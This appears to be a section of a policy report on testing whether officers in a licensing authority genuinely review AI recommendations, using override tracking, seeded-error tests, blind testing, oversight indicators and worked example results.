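When the queue is too long, the authority can hire officers, let applicants wait or send fewer cases to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, sending the reviewer every case can be less safe than sending only some. This wasn't a study of people, but it suggests that adding sign-offs can make a review worse.

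### Checking authority and skill

An authority can test whether officers really have the power to disagree with the AI by following 50 overrides through to the decision letters. It should count how many of them managers reversed, and compare this with how often managers reverse officers who agree with the AI. If managers reverse 15 of the 50 overrides but hardly any agreements, officers will soon learn that agreeing with the AI is safer.

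The test should also cover how overriding a recommendation affects the officer, including the extra minutes, any questions from a manager, and the effect on targets and appraisals. The Dutch Data Protection Authority asks whether assessors can disregard, correct or add to the data the algorithm used. If an officer can reject a score but can't correct the false conviction in the data behind it, the same wrong score may come back at the next renewal. The regulator's draft also says that reviewers must use their authority when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

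A literal version of the ICO's mystery shopping can test whether officers will stand by their disagreement with the system. After an officer rejects a planted recommendation, the screen could show a false confidence score of 98%. An officer who then accepts the recommendation without any new fact about the applicant probably lacks the confidence to overrule the system in practice. The test team should explain the deception soon afterwards, or officers may distrust accurate warnings.

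To test officers' skill, the authority can switch off the recommendations and have officers decide files with known answers. Falling scores over several years would suggest that officers were losing the ability to decide without AI, or that new officers had never acquired it. Ghanem recommends regular unaided practice as well as tests, which seems sensible because a test can only reveal the decline.

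Officers will do better if they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may overstate accuracy because analysts behave differently, and Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples. To disguise the test, the authority could schedule regular days without AI for everyone and mix the test files with real ones.

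### Proposed indicators and the trouble with targets

Several 2026 papers turn these conditions into indicators. Ghanem's indicators are for software security and the others are for AI agents, but most would also work in a licensing office.

| What the review needs | Proposed indicator | Proposed in | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Catch rate on seeded errors without AI help | Ghanem | Officers prepare for announced tests |
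| Time | Median review time compared with the time available | Ghanem | Half the reviews could take seconds |
| Information | Number of decision records with missing fields | Ghanem | Software fills in fields that nobody read |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions with a view recorded first | Ghanem | Officers enter the same view every time |
| Continued attention | Catch rate over time, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate | Ghanem | Officers recognise tests or make token overrides |
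| Manageable workload | Age of the queue, approvals per hour and share of cases passed to a senior colleague | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Officers clear the queue by approving everything |
| Genuine approval | Approval time, edits, rejections and the quality of sampled reviews | *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Changes to punctuation count as edits |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in a drill | Ghanem | Managers choose a quiet day |

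These indicators are reasonable, but Ghanem offers his as part of a framework and reports no experiment testing whether meeting them leads to better decisions. He also goes slightly too far in saying that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, an officer who handles 100 files has a 37% chance of having no errors to override.

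Any of these figures becomes less reliable once a manager turns it into a target. A minimum override rate is the worst target, because it can force officers to override correct recommendations to appear independent. Suppose the authority requires 3%, and the supplier then improves the system until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong. To meet the target, officers must override 300 of every 10,000 recommendations when only 100 are wrong, so at least 200 applicants get a worse decision.

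*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and that someone also needs to examine cases. A high catch rate doesn't prove it either, since officers can raise theirs by overriding the AI more often. A minimum reading time encourages them to leave files open without reading them.

Airport screening shows that a target can still be useful. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate on projected images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The test images have known answers, so a screener can't meet this target by disagreeing at random, as an officer can with an override quota. The licensing authority should likewise investigate a low catch rate, and should report the catch rate together with false overrides. The test team should keep changing the seeded errors, as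 Ghanem recommends, because people will learn any fixed set.

### Legal thresholds and proposed ones

None of the general laws on automated decisions discussed earlier sets a minimum catch rate, reading time or override rate, and neither does the ICO's draft guidance on meaningful human involvement. In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to keep caseloads manageable and document a test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and tolerances, but organisations choose the figures.

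The EU's minimum hit rate for airport screeners is binding, but only in aviation security. The Houston laboratory set its 5% goal itself. The 95% confidence level is a statistical convention, and Ghanem explicitly leaves it to the organisation to set the thresholds.

Lijo proposes that checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the time needed to check a draft, *c* the time lost to a missed error and *R* the time needed to fix an error the reviewer finds. If κ is 5 minutes, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, the threshold is 0.85%, and an office would need 352 drafts without an error to show that the AI had reached it. The formula helps an office that wants review only to correct errors. It leaves out the value of a hearing and of having someone answer for the decision, and an unreviewed decision doesn't legally count as a human one even when the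 error rate is below the threshold.

The authority will therefore have to choose most of its own thresholds. Before the tests, it should publish them and say what it will do if the review falls short, because once a review has scored 70%, it is easy to find a reason why 70% is good enough.

### Two possible results for the licensing authority

Suppose the authority tells applicants that officers decide all 10,000 cases and that their review protects people from the AI's mistakes. The system wrongly recommends 300 refusals, and the authority runs the tests for a year.

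| Test | Result that defeats the claim | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors caught | 9 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Agreed refusals that experts consider wrong | 27 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Overrides that experts consider right | 50 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| First views that differed from the recommendation and that officers kept | 4 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Median time on new applications that need 20 minutes | 50 seconds | 18 minutes |
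| Overrides that managers reversed without a new fact | 15 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

In the unfavourable case, the reading times are the strongest evidence against the claim that officers decide. Nobody can weigh a long file in 50 seconds, so the authority should treat the affected decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. The 27 wrong refusals in 100 separately disprove the claim that the review protects applicants.

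If officers spent 18 minutes on each file, understood the system and were free to overrule it, but still caught only nine seeded errors, they might well be meaningfully involved in the legal sense. The authority could then say that people made the decisions, but not that the review was an effective safeguard.

The favourable results support both claims. If the seeded errors resemble the real ones, officers catch about 95% of the 500 wrong recommendations, or 475. Experts approve of 83% of the officers' overrides, so the officers also introduce roughly 95 errors. Wrong decisions therefore fall from 500 to about 120. The authority would still need to check how often officers contacted applicants before refusing them, because an office could achieve these results without giving anyone a hearing.

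Results can also be mixed. If officers catch 57 of the 60 seeded errors but experts reject 27 of 100 agreed refusals, the authority should believe the experts, because those refusals involve real applicants and the system's own mistakes. The officers' high score probably means that the seeded errors were too easy to find.
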